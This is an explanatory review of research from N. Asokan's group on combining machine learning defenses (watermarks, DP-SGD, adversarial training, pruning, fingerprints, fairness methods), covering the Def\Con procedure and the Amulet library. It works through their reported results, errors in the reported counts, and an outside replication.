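# Combining machine learning defenses and measuring their side effects: Def\Con and Amulet, from N. Asokan's research group

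## Why defenses interfere with each other

Machine learning (ML) defenses protect a model from attack, prevent leaks of its training data, or keep it from treating particular groups unfairly. Researchers usually design and test each defense for one such problem, but a model in use tends to have several at once. For example, a bank might train a model on past loans to score new applicants for credit. The bank should prevent applicants from turning a refusal into an approval with trivial edits to a form, outsiders from learning whose loans the model was trained on, and competitors from copying the model. It should also ensure that the scores do not disadvantage one sex or ethnic group. Published defenses exist for each of these four problems, but there is much less evidence about what happens when a bank applies all four defenses to the same model.

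N. Asokan, a systems-security researcher at the University of Waterloo, calls such problems "meta-concerns", meaning that they arise across attacks and defenses rather than within any one of them. The slides of a May 2025 talk, *Meta concerns in ML security/privacy*, include two such concerns: whether researchers assume realistic attackers, and whether developers can deploy several defenses together. While working on the second, Asokan's group and its collaborators developed two tools. Def\Con is a short procedure for predicting whether existing defenses will work in combination, and Amulet is a Python library for measuring how a defense affects risks it was not designed for.

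### Risks, defenses and stages

Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, sort the ways a model can fail into eight risks, three of them to security, four to privacy and one to fairness. For the bank they would look like this:

| Risk | What it would mean for the credit model |
|---|---|
| Evasion | An applicant changes a few minor entries on the form and the model gives a wrong score. |
| Poisoning | Someone slips malicious records into the training data. In a backdoor attack, those records teach the model to give a chosen output whenever a certain pattern appears. |
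| Model theft | A competitor copies the model outright, or queries it many times and trains an imitation on the answers. |
| Membership inference | An outsider finds out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. |
| Attribute inference | An outsider deduces something that a person did not disclose, such as race. |
| Data reconstruction | An outsider recovers training records, or the average record of a class such as defaulters. |
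| Distribution inference | An outsider learns a statistic about the training data as a whole, such as the share of women. |
| Discriminatory behavior | The model gives systematically different results to different demographic groups. |

*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024), the paper that introduced Def\Con, sorts defenses into three groups by when they act. The first group changes the data before training, the second changes the training procedure, and the third works after training, on the finished model, its inputs or its outputs.

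Outlier removal drops unusual records before training, on the assumption that poisoned records will be among them. Watermarking often happens at this stage too. A model's owner adds odd inputs with wrong labels to the training data, and the model learns those labels. A suspect model that gives the same wrong answers to those inputs is probably a copy. This kind of watermark is a backdoor used for a legitimate purpose. With a data watermark, the owner of a dataset marks some of the records so that they can recognize any model trained on them.

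Adversarial training, the usual defense against evasion, acts during training. It replaces training inputs with perturbed versions, chosen to cause the largest error within a fixed limit, so that small perturbations no longer change the output. DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) also acts here. It clips the adjustment that each record makes to the model and adds random noise, and so provides differential privacy. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set Q of models that the training algorithm A might produce,

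Pr[A(D) ∈ Q] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ Q] + δ.

The privacy budget ε limits how far one record can shift the odds of any outcome, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. δ is a small allowance for cases where this limit fails. DP-SGD protects mainly against membership inference and data reconstruction. Waheed and colleagues also list attribute inference among the attacks it protects against, and they know of no defense with a theoretical guarantee against distribution inference. Adversarial debiasing aims to make a model fairer by training a second network to guess a person's group from the model's output, then adjusting the model until the guesses fail.

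After training, an owner can fingerprint a model by extracting an identifying trait, without changing the model, and checking whether a suspect model has the same trait. Developers can also generate explanations at this stage. These show how much each attribute of an input contributed to the output, and auditors can use them to detect discrimination. Developers can often pursue one aim at several stages. For example, they can watermark a model by altering the training data, the training objective, or a few of the finished model's answers.

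### Side effects and conflicts

The bank has two questions to ask about any plan. The first is whether a defense changes a risk it was not designed for. For example, adversarial training against evasion might make it easier to find out whose records trained the model. Such a change, whether it raises or lowers the risk, is an unintended interaction. The second question is whether defenses remain as effective when combined. If the bank applies DP-SGD to a watermarked model, it needs to know whether the watermark will still identify a stolen copy and whether the training records will be as private as DP-SGD alone would make them. Two defenses conflict if combining them makes at least one less effective than it is alone, and are compatible otherwise.

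When a defense depends on a risk, another defense can interfere with it by reducing that risk, even as a side effect. For example, a backdoor watermark works only in a model that poisoning can affect, so anything that makes the model resistant to poisoning can weaken the watermark.

### Six pairs tested together

Szyller and Asokan (2022) began the group's work with a study of conflicts between defenses, *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, published at the AAAI conference in 2023. They combined each of three ways of proving ownership with adversarial training and with DP-SGD. The model watermark consisted of 100 images from an unrelated dataset. The data watermark, called radioactive data, imperceptibly changed 10 percent of the training images. The fingerprint, called dataset inference, relied on how far the owner's training records lie from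 the model's decision boundary, the surface that separates one output from another.

Szyller and Asokan tested the pairs on three standard image benchmarks, MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs). They ran the training ten times for each pair on each dataset, and trained more than 1,000 models in the whole study. They declared a conflict if the combination lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, accuracy on perturbed inputs by more than 10 points, or watermark accuracy (the share of watermark images that receive their planted label) by more than 30 points. For the data watermark, they declared a conflict if the model's loss on clean and marked images differed by less than 0.01. For the fingerprint, they declared one if the p-value of the ownership test did not stay below 0.001.

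| Pair | Measure (alone → combined) | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model watermark, DP-SGD | Watermark accuracy | 97% → 36% | 99% → 30% | 97% → 12% | Conflict |
| Model watermark, adversarial training | Accuracy on perturbed inputs | 95% → 88% | 69% → 51% | 82% → 65% | Conflict on the last two |
| Data watermark, DP-SGD | Loss difference | 0.284 → 0.091 | 0.191 → 0.11 | 0.202 → 0.19 | Compatible |
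| Data watermark, adversarial training | Loss difference | 0.284 → 0.001 | 0.191 → 0.000 | 0.202 → 0.003 | Conflict |
| Fingerprint, DP-SGD | p-value | about 10⁻³⁰ or less | same | same | Compatible |
| Fingerprint, adversarial training | p-value | about 10⁻³⁰ or less | same | same | Compatible |

The model watermark fails under DP-SGD because its images are outliers that the model has to memorize one by one, and DP-SGD limits how much any one image can affect training. A ten-class model trained without the watermark would match about 10 of the 100 labels by chance, so the 36 and 30 matches left on the simpler datasets are still some evidence of copying, but the 12 left on CIFAR-10 are not. The data watermark held up better because its marked images all push the model in a few common directions, so the signal doesn't depend on any single image. Its signal on MNIST still fell by about two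 thirds, and the pair counts as compatible only because the threshold is far below what remained. Szyller and Asokan say that acceptable thresholds depend on the application.

The model watermark survived adversarial training almost perfectly, at 97 to 99 percent, but robustness fell. This surprised Szyller and Asokan, who had expected harm to the watermark. They conjecture that the watermark images end up close to ordinary ones inside the model, where their random labels make it easier for an attacker to find a damaging perturbation. In the later Def\Con paper, Duddu and colleagues cite this experiment for the opposite effect, writing that adversarial training suppresses the backdoors on which the watermark depends. Both accounts lead to the verdict "conflict", but the measurements are a better guide to which protection an owner will lose. Adversarial training did destroy the data watermark,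 because it perturbs every training image and so erases the contrast between marked and clean ones.

Dataset inference remained effective in both combinations, but it can produce false positives. When Szyller and Asokan split CIFAR-10 into two random halves and trained a model on each, the method flagged the second model as stolen from the first (p = 10⁻¹²), although the two shared no training images. The same could well happen to two lenders that train models separately on data from similar customers.

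No pair failed on ordinary accuracy, but that result makes DP-SGD look better than it is. Szyller and Asokan compared each combination with models that already had one defense, and on CIFAR-10, DP-SGD alone had cut accuracy from 92 to 38 percent. They judged two combinations compatible in that setting, but hardly anyone would deploy such an inaccurate model.

Weakening one defense to restore the other did not produce a satisfactory balance. Szyller and Asokan then tried training on the watermark images separately, without the second defense. With DP-SGD, this restored watermark accuracy to 97 percent on MNIST and 99 percent on Fashion-MNIST, but only to 67 percent on CIFAR-10. It is doubtful that such a model keeps its formal privacy guarantee, because the updates made without DP-SGD change the same weights. Separate training did not resolve either conflict with adversarial training.

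People who apply conflicting defenses may not know of each other. Szyller and Asokan describe a developer who buys data that the supplier has marked, has a training service build the model and embed a watermark, and also wants adversarial training. That developer would erase the supplier's mark and get less robustness than expected. Testing every combination in advance is hardly practical, because testing six pairs took more than 1,000 models and the number of combinations grows quickly with a third or fourth defense.

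### Overfitting and memorization

To anticipate interactions without testing them all, one needs some idea of their cause. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, a survey that won a Distinguished Paper Award at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, conjecture that unintended interactions come from overfitting and memorization. A model overfits when it does better on its training data than on new data, and the gap in accuracy measures by how much. Memorization concerns a single record. It is the probability that the model gives record i its correct label after training on the whole set S, minus the same probability after training on S without that record:

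mem(i) = Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ | trained on S] − Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ | trained on S without i].

A value near one means that the model gets the record right only because it was trained on it. Many attacks exploit overfitting or memorization, and an effective defense may increase, reduce or rely on either one. The survey breaks these two causes down into eight factors, including the size of the training set, the model's capacity (roughly, its number of parameters) and how distinguishable its outputs are between different sets of data. A defense should raise a risk if its effectiveness and the risk change in the same direction as a factor increases, and lower the risk if they change in opposite directions.

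Adversarial training, for example, makes a model fit perturbed versions of its training records, which gives some of those records more influence on its outputs. The outputs then differ more between records the model trained on and records it did not. Membership inference detects this difference, so adversarial training should increase the risk of membership inference, and experiments have found that it does.

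The factors in this example conflict. The survey's tables list six that adversarial training and membership inference have in common, and only distinguishability and model capacity imply a higher risk. The other four imply a lower one: the size of the training set, the number of rare cases in it, the model's preference for stable attributes, and the distance of records from the decision boundary. When factors conflict, Duddu and colleagues use expert judgment to pick the dominant one, and for inference attacks they pick distinguishability because most of these attacks depend on it. That is reasonable, but a bank that had no expert, or didn't already know the experimental result, could easily have predicted a lower risk.

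Duddu and colleagues also tested the method on two interactions that nobody had studied. They predicted that adversarial debiasing would make data reconstruction harder. On census data with ten attributes per person, the attacker's reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95. With 20 or 30 attributes, debiasing made no significant difference, as they had expected. They also predicted that explanations leak information about the make-up of the training data, and this held for most of the proportions of women they tried in that data. They tested only these two predictions, on pairs chosen because the code was available. Duddu and colleagues say the framework identifies correlations, not causes, and it has too few factors to determine the outcome of several interactions that involve poisoning or model theft.

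The group concluded from the survey that it needed software to test interactions systematically, according to the Secure Systems Group's *Unintended Interactions among ML Defenses and Risks* (2024). By May 2024, an early version of Amulet had six defenses and eight attacks. The paper on Def\Con, which deals with conflicts between defenses, came first. Duddu and colleagues posted *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* as a preprint on 14 November 2024 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in August 2025. The paper on Amulet, which deals with a defense's effect on other risks, followed in September 2025. Waheed and colleagues have since revised it to cover a three-billion-parameter language model, Llama-3.2-3B.

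## Predicting whether defenses can be combined

Before Def\Con, developers could combine two defenses either by rewriting the training procedure to serve both aims or by leaving the defenses unchanged and applying them at different stages.

Rewriting usually means changing the training objective, the quantity that training minimizes. To make its credit model both robust and fair, for example, the bank could minimize

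(1/n) Σᵢ max_δ ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) + λ·G.

The first term, for adversarial training, is the average loss ℓ over the n training records, each with its most damaging perturbation δ. G measures how differently the model treats demographic groups, and λ sets the weight of that difference. Adding such a penalty to the objective is called fairness regularization.

Most of the earlier work that Duddu and colleagues survey in the Def\Con paper takes this approach, which has several drawbacks. The terms of the objective can conflict. For example, adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the training records, while fairness regularization brings it closer, so improving one tends to weaken the other or reduce ordinary accuracy. Duddu and colleagues think this is why researchers have struggled to combine more than two defenses. Fingerprints and explanations are not part of training, so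 there is no obvious term to add for them. A rewritten objective also fits only the defenses it was written for, and sometimes only one kind of model. One method of combining privacy with fairness works for logistic regression but not for neural networks.

The placement rule says that two defenses are compatible exactly when they act at different stages, and applying it doesn't require rewriting the defenses. Duddu and colleagues credit the rule to Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2023), who asked in *Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier* where in a privacy-preserving pipeline developers should deal with fairness. The credit is odd, because one of Yaghini and Liu's own systems is a counterexample. In that system, several models trained on separate private data vote on labels for public data, and a final model learns from those labels. The privacy noise and the fairness constraints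 both act on the votes, which Duddu and colleagues classify as before training, yet the two defenses are compatible. The rule also wrongly predicts that a backdoor watermark and DP-SGD are compatible, since they act at different stages, but Szyller and Asokan found that they conflict. And because the rule allows only one defense at each of the three stages, it can't be used to combine more than three defenses.

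Duddu and colleagues set four requirements for a better method. It should correctly identify which combinations work (accurate), handle two or more defenses (scalable), leave the defenses unmodified so that users need no expert knowledge (non-invasive), and apply to many kinds of defense (general). They judged that rewriting the objective is partly accurate and fails the other three requirements. The placement rule meets those three but is also only partly accurate, so they started from it and tried to correct its errors.

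### The four steps

Def\Con checks for two causes of conflict. A later defense can remove a risk that an earlier defense relies on, as when DP-SGD weakens a backdoor watermark, or it can override the changes the earlier defense made. Duddu and colleagues do not claim that these are the only causes.

Whether a defense can override another depends on how much it changes. A global change alters the model or every training record, such as pruning, which deletes the parameters that respond most to backdoors, or replacing the whole dataset with synthetic records. A local change affects only particular records or answers, such as when the owner adds a watermark to the data. Fingerprints and explanations make no change.

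A user first lists the available versions of each defense by stage. For each pair of versions, the user then goes through these steps, in which D1 is the defense applied first and D2 the one applied second:

- S1: Do D1 and D2 act at the same stage? If they do, go to S2. If not, go to S3. Def\Con checks for overriding only within a stage, and for dependence on a risk only between stages.
- S2: Does D2 make a global change? If it does, predict a conflict, because D2 will override what D1 did. A network that trains for one aim and then for another, for example, tends to lose the first, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. If D2 makes a local change or none, predict that the pair is compatible, because D1's work stays largely in place.
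- S3: Does D1 rely on a risk? If not, predict that the pair is compatible, because D2 cannot take away a risk that D1 doesn't need. If it does, go to S4.
- S4: Does D2 reduce that risk, either by design or as a side effect? If it does, predict a conflict, because D1 will stop working. If not, predict that the pair is compatible.

This takes minutes with pen and paper, and the user trains no models. However, S4 requires knowledge of side effects. For example, a user who did not know that adversarial training can suppress backdoors would answer it wrongly. The steps also don't cover ordinary accuracy, so the user has to check that separately.

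### Properties of eleven defenses

Duddu and colleagues give the answers for the eleven defenses they tested. In their table, the relevant risks for S3 and S4 are backdoors and adversarial examples (inputs perturbed to cause a wrong output).

| Defense | Stage | Change (S2) | Relies on a risk (S3) | Reduces such a risk (S4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model watermark, backdoor | Before | Local | Yes | No |
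| Data watermark, backdoor | Before | Local | Yes | No |
| Adversarial training | During | Global | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | During | Global | No | Yes |
| Model watermark, in the objective | During | Global | Yes | No |
| DP-SGD | During | Global | No | Yes |
| Fairness regularization | During | Global | No | No |
| Pruning | After | Global | No | Yes |
| Model watermark, in the outputs | After | Local | No | No |
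| Fingerprint | After | None | No | No |
| Explanations | After | None | No | No |

Many of these entries never affect a prediction. S3 concerns the earlier of two defenses at different stages, so it never applies to a defense that acts after training, and S4 never applies to one that acts before training. The table also records only "yes" or "no", without naming the risk. For a new defense, a user should write down which risk it relies on, because removing backdoors does not harm a defense that relies on something else.

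All five defenses that act during training make global changes, so S2 predicts a conflict for each of the ten pairs among them. Adversarial training, DP-SGD and fairness regularization would meet three of the bank's four needs, but under Def\Con, it could not combine any two of them unchanged. The bank would have to find a version of one that acts at another stage, or go back to rewriting the objective.

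Duddu and colleagues argue that other defenses do not use up any of the privacy budget in differential privacy. Changes to the data before DP-SGD happen inside the protected area, they say, and anything done afterwards to a private model leaves its guarantee intact. The first version of the paper limited the second claim to defenses that do not query the private data again. The published version omits this condition, which matters because dataset inference, the fingerprint in the table, compares training records with other records. The model's guarantee doesn't cover what the owner reveals from that comparison.

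### Worked predictions

Suppose the bank adds a backdoor watermark to its training data and later fine-tunes the model on clean records, in case a data supplier has planted a backdoor. The two defenses act at different stages (S1), and the watermark relies on the model's susceptibility to backdoors (S3). Fine-tuning on clean data is meant to remove backdoors (S4), and it acts on the bank's own backdoor as well as any malicious one. Def\Con therefore predicts a conflict, while the placement rule would predict that the defenses are compatible.

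If the bank instead uses adversarial training and then generates explanations for its auditors, the two defenses again operate at different stages. Adversarial training does not rely on a risk, so the procedure ends at S3 and predicts that the two are compatible. The placement rule gives the same answer.

Order matters when two defenses act at the same stage. Suppose the bank prunes its model and then watermarks the outputs. To watermark them, it gives deliberately wrong answers to a small share of queries, so that a copy trained on its answers will learn the wrong ones too. Both defenses act after training, so S2 applies. The watermark comes second and makes only a local change, so Def\Con predicts that the pair is compatible. If the bank prunes second instead, the pruning makes a global change, and Def\Con predicts a conflict. The placement rule would reject both orders.

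For three or more defenses, Duddu and colleagues break the combination into pairs:

- M1: If a stage has only one defense, take that defense as it is.
- M2: If a stage has several, try them in different orders, and apply S1 to S4 to each neighboring pair. Discard every order that contains a conflict. If an order without one remains, treat the whole sequence as a single defense.
- M3: Compare the stages with each other, checking whether any defense at an earlier stage relies on a risk that a defense at a later stage reduces.
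- M4: Report a conflict as soon as any check finds one. If none does, report that the combination is compatible.

Suppose the bank wants a data watermark, fairness regularization and explanations. Each acts at a different stage, so M1 applies three times and M2 is not needed. M3 requires three comparisons. The data watermark relies on a backdoor, but neither fairness regularization nor explanations protect against backdoors, so the watermark is compatible with both. Fairness regularization relies on no risk, so it is compatible with explanations. All three are therefore compatible under M4.

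The bank would need M2 if it wanted pruning, explanations and an output watermark, which all act after training. Pruning is the only one of the three that makes a global change, so it has to come first to avoid a conflict. Two of the six possible orders start with pruning, and the bank can use either.

Checking pairs assumes that three defenses conflict only if two of them do. Duddu and colleagues call it "principled and not limiting", but they concede in an appendix that combining more than two defenses can introduce conflicts. For instance, three defenses might each weaken a watermark slightly, and do enough damage to count as a conflict only when all three are used.

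### Conflicts the steps cannot find

Def\Con checks for each cause of conflict in only some positions, so it can miss conflicts that arise from those causes. S3 and S4 cover cases where the earlier defense relies on a risk, but the later defense can rely on one too. For example, Duddu and colleagues' own survey includes a fingerprint made from adversarial examples, which fails on adversarially trained models. Adversarial training comes first and relies on no risk, so S3 would end with "compatible".

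Dependence on a risk can also matter within a stage. If the bank adds a backdoor watermark to its data and then removes outliers, both defenses act before training. S2 would predict that they are compatible, because removing particular records counts as a local change, but the removed records could well be the watermark. Conversely, Def\Con never checks whether a defense overrides one from an earlier stage, as pruning might override adversarial training.

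S2 can also err in the opposite direction, because a global change does not always undo an earlier defense. In *Defenses at Odds* (2026), a study of 144 ordered combinations of defenses for large language models, later defenses weakened the earlier protection in some cases but preserved or strengthened it in others. The outcome also varied between models, whereas Def\Con makes the same prediction for every model. The researchers trained each combination only once, so a conflict found for a particular pair might not recur.

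### Two versions of the rule

The Def\Con paper contains two versions of the same-stage rule, and they disagree. In the main text, a global change by D2 is enough for a conflict, whatever D1 does. Appendix B restates the procedure formally. It describes each defense by its stage S, its type of change C, the risk R it relies on and the set P of risks it protects against, and has three rules:

- If S₁ = S₂ and both C₁ and C₂ are global, the defenses conflict.
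- If S₁ ≠ S₂ and R₁ is in P₂, they conflict.
- In all other cases they are compatible.

The appendix's first rule predicts a conflict only if both changes are global. If a bank watermarks its model's outputs and then prunes the model, the main text predicts a conflict because pruning is global, but the appendix predicts that the pair is compatible because the watermark is local. When pruning, explanations and an output watermark are combined, the main text allows two of the six possible orders, and the appendix allows all six.

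Among the eleven defenses in the table, the two versions disagree only when pruning follows an output watermark, a fingerprint or explanations. Duddu and colleagues applied pruning first whenever they tested it with one of these, so the disagreement does not affect their results. Users can also avoid it by pruning first, since both versions accept all three combinations in that order.

Neither version is better in every case. The appendix's answer seems more sensible for an output watermark, which alters answers after the model has produced them and so leaves later pruning little to override. But if the bank watermarks its data and then replaces the whole dataset with synthetic records to protect privacy, the watermark is unlikely to survive, and only the main text predicts a conflict. The first version of the paper explicitly counts any defense applied before such a replacement, at the same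 stage, as a conflict.

The choice also affects M2, which checks only neighboring pairs. Under the main text's rule, these checks are enough, because any global change after the first position conflicts with the defense just before it. Under the appendix's rule, M2 would miss a conflict between two global changes if a local change came between them. For example, the bank could make its data private, add a watermark and then transform all the records for fairness, and no neighboring pair would fail the check.

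Appendix B proves that every pair of defenses gets exactly one answer, because "compatible" covers whatever the two conflict rules do not. The main text's steps also give each pair exactly one answer. A rule that called every pair compatible would do the same, so the proof does not show that the answers are right. For that, Duddu and colleagues rely on their experiments, and they write that Def\Con "is likely to incur some errors".

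The proof also doesn't ensure that two users will reach the same answer, because they may classify a defense differently. Duddu and colleagues are themselves inconsistent. Their definition of a global change includes generating synthetic data for privacy or fairness before training, but when they predict the result of combining those two defenses, they call both changes local and conclude that the pair is compatible. Under their own definition, S2 predicts a conflict, as does the appendix.

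## How often the predictions were right, and what to do about a conflict

Duddu and colleagues compared Def\Con's predictions with published results for eight pairs of defenses, six of them from Szyller and Asokan's experiments. They also compared the predictions with their own results for 30 previously untested pairs.

Asokan's group ran each new pair of defenses five times, on two image datasets where possible. On Fashion-MNIST, a small network classified pictures of clothing into ten types. On UTKFace, about 22,500 photographs of faces, a larger network classified people as under 30 or not. The group could measure fairness only on UTKFace, because Fashion-MNIST doesn't record anyone's sex. They kept the settings that had worked for each defense alone. They counted a pair as a conflict if either defense did worse than it did alone on either dataset, even if that defense still gave some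 protection.

| Pairs | Rule | Compatible pairs right | Conflicts right | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known (8) | Def\Con | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 90% |
| Known (8) | Placement rule | 4 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 40% |
| New (30) | Def\Con | 22 of 22 | 5 of 8 | 81% |
| New (30) | Placement rule | 16 of 22 | 0 of 8 | 36% |
| New (30) | Call every pair compatible | 22 of 22 | 0 of 8 | 50% |

For the new pairs, Def\Con's balanced accuracy is (22/22 + 5/8) / 2 = 81 percent, and the placement rule's is (16/22 + 0/8) / 2 = 36 percent. The paper's text gives 18 correct predictions for the placement rule, but its counts add up to 16, which is also the number that yields 36 percent.

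### Weaknesses in the scores

The placement rule is a poor baseline because it does worse than calling every pair compatible. All six same-stage pairs it rejected were compatible, and all eight conflicts were between defenses at different stages. Def\Con's advantage over calling every pair compatible is that it identified five of the eight conflicts.

All five conflicts are between a backdoor watermark and a defense that removes backdoors, and some were certain in advance. Duddu and colleagues planted the usual model watermark and the malicious backdoor in the same way, by adding a white patch to 10 percent of the training images, so the watermark's accuracy and the attack's success are almost the same measurement. After fine-tuning on clean data, for example, both were 10.18 percent on Fashion-MNIST and 46.92 percent on UTKFace. The defenses are compatible only if the watermark's accuracy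 stays high while the attack's success falls, which was not possible in this setup.

For another of the five, Def\Con correctly predicted a conflict, but its reason was wrong on one dataset. Duddu and colleagues put the watermark in the training objective and then pruned the model, which Def\Con predicted would weaken the watermark. On UTKFace, the watermark survived almost perfectly but the pruning failed. The malicious backdoor worked nearly 100 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent with pruning alone.

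Duddu and colleagues refined the design using the same earlier work that the known pairs came from, so the 90 percent on those pairs is not an independent test. That figure also depends on their counting private and fair training data as local changes, which is inconsistent. If they had counted those changes as global, Def\Con would have predicted six of the eight pairs correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 80 percent.

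The new pairs leave out ten combinations in which both defenses act during training. Duddu and colleagues say that developers would have to train for the two aims in turn, which is not a standard way to apply existing defenses. As a result, they never tested the branch of Def\Con that predicts a conflict within a stage. The advice to the bank not to combine adversarial training, DP-SGD and fairness regularization is based on that branch. Another pair, DP-SGD followed by pruning, appears in neither set, apparently because of a counting error. Duddu and colleagues subtracted all eight known pairs from their list, although one of them was never on it.

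The Def\Con paper also gives no numerical threshold for "worse". With one exception, its verdicts on the new pairs fit the rule that two results are similar if their ranges of one standard deviation overlap. In the exception, adversarial training raised the error of explanations on Fashion-MNIST from 0.12 ± 0.03 to 0.22 ± 0.01, but the paper counts the pair as compatible. If it counted as a conflict, Def\Con would have 26 of 30 right and a balanced accuracy of 78 percent. Some of the other results are very noisy. The paper counts pruning followed by an output watermark as compatible, although the backdoor attack's success on UTKFace rose from 9 to 40 percent, because both figures varied widely between runs. The set has only eight conflicts, so catching or missing one more changes the balanced accuracy by about six points.

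### The four wrong predictions

Def\Con's only error on the known pairs was to predict that a data watermark and DP-SGD would conflict. Its table describes data watermarks as backdoors, which DP-SGD suppresses. The watermark in that experiment was radioactive data, which works more like an adversarial example. If a user recorded adversarial examples as the risk instead of backdoors, Def\Con would correctly predict that the watermark conflicts with adversarial training but not with DP-SGD.

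On the new pairs, all three errors were conflicts that Def\Con called compatible:

- **Fairness regularization, then a fingerprint.** The fingerprint's p-value rose to 0.68, far above the 0.05 needed to prove ownership. Duddu and colleagues suspect that fairness regularization shifts the decision boundary, on which the fingerprint depends. This would fit with the fingerprint's survival under adversarial training, which shifts the boundary the other way.
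- **Adversarial training, then pruning.** Accuracy on perturbed images fell from 77 to 46 percent on Fashion-MNIST and from 37 percent to zero on UTKFace. Duddu and colleagues suggest that the parameters that store backdoors overlap with those that provide robustness, so pruning removes both. Def\Con does not check for overriding between stages.
- **A data watermark, then an output watermark.** On UTKFace, the output watermark's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent. On Fashion-MNIST it stayed at 100 percent.

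Of the 25 new pairs predicted to be compatible, 22 were (88 percent), compared with 73 percent of all the new pairs. The bank should still test such a pair before relying on it, especially if it wants both fairness and a fingerprint.

### Retuning a conflicting pair

Duddu and colleagues then checked whether different settings could resolve the eight conflicts. They tried combinations from a grid, varying the weight given to robustness or fairness, the pruning threshold, the size of the watermark's patch, the share of images or answers that carry a watermark, and the number of fingerprints. For fairness with a fingerprint, they report 36 experiments, though the grid they describe (4 × 4 × 3) has 48 combinations.

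Retuning fully resolved only the conflict between the data watermark and the output watermark. One of 18 settings raised the output watermark's accuracy on UTKFace from 62 to 70 percent. It reached 78 percent alone, but the difference is within the noise. This setting used a smaller patch on 30 percent of the training images instead of 10 percent, and gave deliberately wrong answers to 2 percent of queries instead of 0.2 percent. At that rate, the bank would deliberately score one applicant in 50 wrongly, which is hardly acceptable. Ordinary accuracy also fell from 79 to 76 percent.

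The 86 percent in the paper's abstract comes from this one success. Reclassifying the pair leaves 23 compatible pairs and seven conflicts, which raises Def\Con's score to (23/23 + 5/7) / 2 = 86 percent. The paper compares this with the placement rule's old score of 36 percent, which should rise to 37. Since the 86 percent depends on choosing the best of several settings for a pair that had failed, 81 percent is the better estimate of how well Def\Con does with defenses that haven't been retuned.

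Retuning also helped a data watermark survive pruning, but only on Fashion-MNIST. Pruning is weak on that dataset, where the backdoor attack still succeeded 66 percent of the time after pruning alone. No setting resolved the other six conflicts.

Duddu and colleagues give four reasons retuning can fail. There may be no setting that affects the cause of the conflict, the range of settings may be too narrow, or the search may settle on a poor solution when a better one exists. In that last case, they suggest random or Bayesian search instead of grid search. The two defenses may also be fundamentally incompatible, but a failed search can't prove that. It would take a theoretical analysis, which they leave to future work.

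### Combining three defenses

To show that Def\Con works for more than two defenses, Duddu and colleagues added a third defense to pairs that had already worked. Their text mentions five such combinations, but the results cover six:

| Combination, in order | Datasets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, explanations, output watermark | Both | Explanation error of 0.96 on Fashion-MNIST, against 0.12 alone |
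| Fine-tuning on clean data, explanations, output watermark | Both | No clear loss |
| Pruning, explanations, output watermark | Both | No clear loss on UTKFace; Fashion-MNIST figures unreliable |
| Data watermark, fairness regularization, explanations | UTKFace | No clear loss |
| Data watermark, fairness regularization, output watermark | UTKFace | No clear loss |
| Fairness regularization, pruning, explanations | UTKFace | No clear loss |

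The paper presents all six as effective, but two need qualifying. With adversarial training, the explanations had eight times their usual error on Fashion-MNIST, which should count as a conflict under the paper's own criterion. For the combination with pruning, the Fashion-MNIST figures are almost certainly a copying error, since they are identical to those for fine-tuning in every decimal place. They include a backdoor success rate of 9.81 percent, whereas pruning left that rate between 59 and 80 percent in every pair tested on that dataset.

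When the data watermark, fairness regularization and explanations that the bank considered earlier were combined, the watermark was detectable in every run and accuracy was 78 percent. The fairness gap, which compares how often the model gives a given answer to men and women with the same true label, was exactly zero in all five runs. Fairness regularization alone left a gap of 11 points, and neither a watermark nor an explanation should make a model fairer, so the bank should check this result before relying on it.

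Duddu and colleagues call these examples illustrative. They did not test any combination of three defenses that Def\Con predicts will fail, so the examples show that three defenses can work together but not how accurately Def\Con predicts which combinations will. Aalto SSG's *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems*, a summary that Asokan's group posted in June 2026, repeats the counts of seven out of eight and 27 out of 30, and describes the results for three defenses as the first in the literature.

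### Landseer, an outside test

A group at Purdue University has since tested many of the same pairs. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes their framework, which runs combinations of defenses automatically instead of predicting their results. The framework packages each defense with the software it needs, so that defenses written for incompatible systems can run one after another. It then generates every valid combination and order, and reuses steps that combinations share. To find the source of a problem, it compares each combination with the same combination minus one defense, and looks for the smallest combination in which the problem appears.

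Getting published defenses to run was difficult. Sharma and colleagues surveyed 35, of which 11 had no public code, four worked only on tabular data, and six had bugs the researchers could not fix. They included 11 defenses and ran more than 700 combinations on CIFAR-10. They ignored changes of less than 2 percent and called those above 5 percent severe.

Eleven of their pairs also have a result in the Def\Con paper. The two groups agree on eight, and Sharma and colleagues found conflicts in the three on which they disagree: adversarial training with a fingerprint, DP-SGD with a fingerprint, and adversarial training with explanations. For one of the eight, adversarial training with pruning, both groups' experiments found a conflict that Def\Con had failed to predict. Def\Con's predictions therefore match Landseer's results for seven of the eleven pairs. They are right about all five compatible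 pairs but only two of the six conflicts, both involving a backdoor watermark. Their balanced accuracy is 67 percent.

The two disagreements about fingerprints are weak evidence against Def\Con. Taking a fingerprint doesn't change a model, so it cannot make the model less robust or less private, even though Szyller and Asokan, as Sharma and colleagues point out, didn't report how well the other defense worked after fingerprinting. Sharma and colleagues also report that adding a fingerprint or explanations to a large combination greatly improved robustness, which is equally implausible and suggests that some of their differences are noise. Their thresholds are much stricter than Szyller and Asokan's, and they measured privacy by the success of membership inference rather than by the privacy budget.

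The disagreement about explanations is more serious. Sharma and colleagues suggest that it may have arisen because they used a different explanation method and dataset, but Duddu and colleagues' own figures for Fashion-MNIST show the same harm. Duddu and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold for other implementations of a defense, and this disagreement is a reason to doubt that.

Landseer also reports on the pair missing from the Def\Con tests, DP-SGD and backdoor removal after training. The two did not conflict, which is what Def\Con would predict.

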